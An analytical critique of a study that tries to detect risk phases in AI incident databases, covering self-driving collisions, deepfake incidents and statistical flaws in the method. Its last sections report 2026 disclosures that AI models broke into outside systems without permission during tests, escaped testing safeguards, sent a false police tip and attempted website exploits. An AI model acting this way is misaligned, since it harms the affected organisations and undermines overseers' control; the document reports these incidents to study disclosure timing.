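The two monthly counts have a correlation of 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for slow reporting raises the correlation to 0.199, still below the roughly 0.21 needed for statistical significance. The correlation is low partly because the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a supervising driver.

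The researchers then applied the phase rules to each series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. But the news series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put it in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The official series was never in that phase, so the two could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. The news count may therefore carry a little information about the official phase in months with reported incidents.

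PELT found three breakpoints in the news series and five in the official one:

| Series | Breakpoints |
|---|---|
| News reports | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| Collision reports | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

The two exact matches could be a coincidence. Every date in the table is a multiple of five months after January 2019, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times if the search had considered every month. The changepoint library ruptures considers only every fifth point by default, which would explain the pattern. With only 14 possible dates, the two series would share about one breakpoint by chance on average, and two or more 27% of the time.

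Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistical pipeline can't recover the pattern in the official data from news reports, and that experts should make the final judgement. To demonstrate this, they left out the Tesla incidents, read the remaining reports, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is sensible, but they already knew the industry's history and had the official data. A fair test would need a panel without that knowledge or access to the data.

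### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

For deepfakes there is no official series to compare with. The database has 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues modelled the expected number each month as

exposure × exp(a + b·t + c·t² + d·searches),

where t is time. They defined the risk signal as the logarithm of the actual count minus the logarithm of the expected one, put it on a scale of standard deviations, and ran PELT on it. PELT placed breakpoints at July 2020 and March 2022. After the second, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean, and the paper describes an irreversible move to an endemic phase lasting 43 months, a year before raw counts surged.

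A finer split, from a lower penalty per breakpoint, tells a different story:

| Period | Months | Incidents a month | Risk signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 15 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 15 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 25 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February 2025 – September 2025 | 8 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

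The large rise in both the counts and the signal comes in January 2023. Combining these averages with the coarser ones gives a signal of about +0.08 from March to December 2022, which is below the paper's cutoff of 0.14 for the endemic phase. The average for the last eight months is also below the cutoff. The 43-month plateau therefore consists of 25 high months, with 10 ordinary months before them and 8 after.

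The published averages also allow a rough comparison of breakpoint dates. A single breakpoint at January 2023 removes 14.0 units of squared error, compared with 13.7 at March 2022. If the first of two breakpoints is at July 2020, placing the second at March 2022 removes 21.8 units, compared with 21.4 at October 2021. These differences are far too small to choose between the dates. The deepfake breakpoints fall on a five-month grid, so PELT probably never tested the months in between.

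### How robust is it?

Abraham and colleagues varied several settings and found a shift from low to high risk each time. These checks are stronger evidence that risk differed between the early and late years than they are for the date of the shift.

PELT returned five segments for penalties of at least 1 but below 3, three for penalties from 3 to 7.5, and two for penalties from 8 to 10. The researchers also varied how fast old software loses weight in the exposure estimate. With a half-life of 6 or 12 months, the main break came after February 2022. With a half-life of 24 months, there were four segments and the main break came after September 2021. The main analysis also uses 24 months but reports three segments and a break after February 2022, so the same stated settings give two different results.

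The check on the phase cutoff adds little. The segments on either side of the cutoff average −0.05 and +0.43, so any cutoff between those values must give the same classification.

A more serious problem is the choice of the constant that sets how widely counts scatter around their expected value. The likelihood was highest at 0.5 (log-likelihood −151.2), but the researchers chose 1.5 (−163.5) because smaller values left residuals too smooth for changepoint detection. Choosing a worse-fitting model for this reason makes false breaks more likely. The researchers say the result also holds at 0.5, but give no dates for that check.

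### Tools that came later

The paper attributes the March 2022 break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, free programs for swapping faces in pictures and video. But Roop appeared in mid-2023 and FaceFusion a few months later, so neither can explain that break or the jump in January 2023. The paper's own appendix says that Roop triggered a "viral explosion" in 2023.

Something else must have raised the count in early 2023. Abraham and colleagues say the surge is hard to separate from the intense press interest in generative AI at the time, and that earlier misuse on obscure forums probably went unreported. Searches for "deepfake" may not reflect a general rise in editors' interest in AI.

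### An exposure estimate that can bend the curve

The exposure estimate is based on stars from GitHub, a code-sharing website where programmers can star projects they like. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months, and rescaled the total to run from 10 to 100.

This index can create a break even when deepfakes haven't changed. Suppose the database records one incident every month and the programs gain no stars for two years. The index halves, so incidents per unit of exposure double and the risk signal rises by 0.69 before standardisation. A popular new program lowers the signal, because its stars raise the expected number of incidents while the recorded number stays the same.

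In the table, the adjustments can affect the signal more than the counts do. In July 2020 the signal fell by almost one standard deviation, although incidents became slightly more common. In February 2025 it fell again while the monthly count doubled. Before 2023 most months probably had no recorded incidents. In such a month the observed count can't fall any further, so a change in the signal can only come from the expected count.

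The smooth time trend in the formula also distorts the result. Subtracting a quadratic curve from a flat series that jumps by 1 in January 2023 leaves a remainder that averages −0.30 over the 15 months before the jump, +0.26 over the next 25 and −0.23 over the last eight. Both the dip before the jump and the recovery after it are artefacts of the curve.

It is uncertain whether the index produced the March 2022 break without seeing its monthly values. A simple test would be to run PELT on the expected counts alone. If PELT finds a break at the same date, the adjustment probably created the breakpoint.

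Rescaling the weighted stars to an index from 10 to 100 is also a problem, because the regression assumes that doubling exposure doubles the expected number of incidents. If the stars grew 200-fold, the index would show only tenfold growth. The eight programs were the most popular in December 2025, so the index leaves out any that people used earlier and then abandoned.

The same weakness affects the paper's estimates of which policies worked. It attributes a fall of 1.78 standard deviations to a TikTok rule change in August 2020, based on a comparison of the three months before with the three months after. At the rate in the table, those six months would contain about two incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework* more cautiously calls the trend in deepfake scams unclassifiable, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and most failures go unreported.

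### Event dates and disclosure dates

A database can date an incident by when it happened or when the public learned of it. This choice reversed the trend in the self-driving data. When incidents were organised by the date they happened, the rate rose by about 44% every three years, while an earlier version organised by report date showed a decline. Incident dates are also easy to get wrong. Abraham and colleagues date the same Cruise accident to October 2023 in one place and January 2023 in another.

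In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Four of these disclosures show how far apart the two dates can be. The April date comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the dates for Gemini and Medicare from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and the month of the Hugging Face intrusion from OpenAI.

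| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | About four months |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| Hugging Face, a platform for AI models | July | 21 July | Under three weeks |

Even the last disclosure date is debatable. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

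Counting each row once, at its earliest date, gives two very different cumulative curves:

| Cumulative count | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By event date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| By disclosure date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two curves are not reliable evidence that models suddenly started to escape their tests in July or that the problem ended in August. The disclosure curve seems to break in July, while the event curve rises steadily from April and then stops.

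The July break occurred partly because one disclosure prompted another. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, and found its three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Nowcasting can't account for incidents found this way, because it assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. A correction based on the one-day median delay for deepfakes would have left the June count at zero.

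The event curve is flat at the end because some incidents hadn't been disclosed yet. The Associated Press lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, which became public on 9 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes another July incident, made public on 23 October. The number of known July events grew from one to three in three months. Hacking attempts on a Canadian government site in May and June became public on 28 September, although the researchers who found them couldn't confidently say whose agents were involved. Incidents continued in October, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) covers three of them.

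Some cases can't go on the event curve. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, for example, but the Associated Press doesn't say when it happened. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports a fourth Anthropic case in September, so the company's original total of three was too low.

Four events are too few to show a trend in either direction. Even if disclosures were independent and equally likely in each half of the six months, all four would fall in the same half one time in eight. The disclosures also weren't independent. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests behind the Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents, and its spokesperson said Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said the first two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern".

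The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first disclosure covers three incidents and six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Anthropic also published the number of runs it reviewed, 141,006, so about one in 23,500 was affected, but a single rate can't show whether such failures are becoming more common.

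Legal reporting deadlines would shorten only part of the delay, because they start when a company learns of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe limits of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, and usually 15 days under California law. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after identifying them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.
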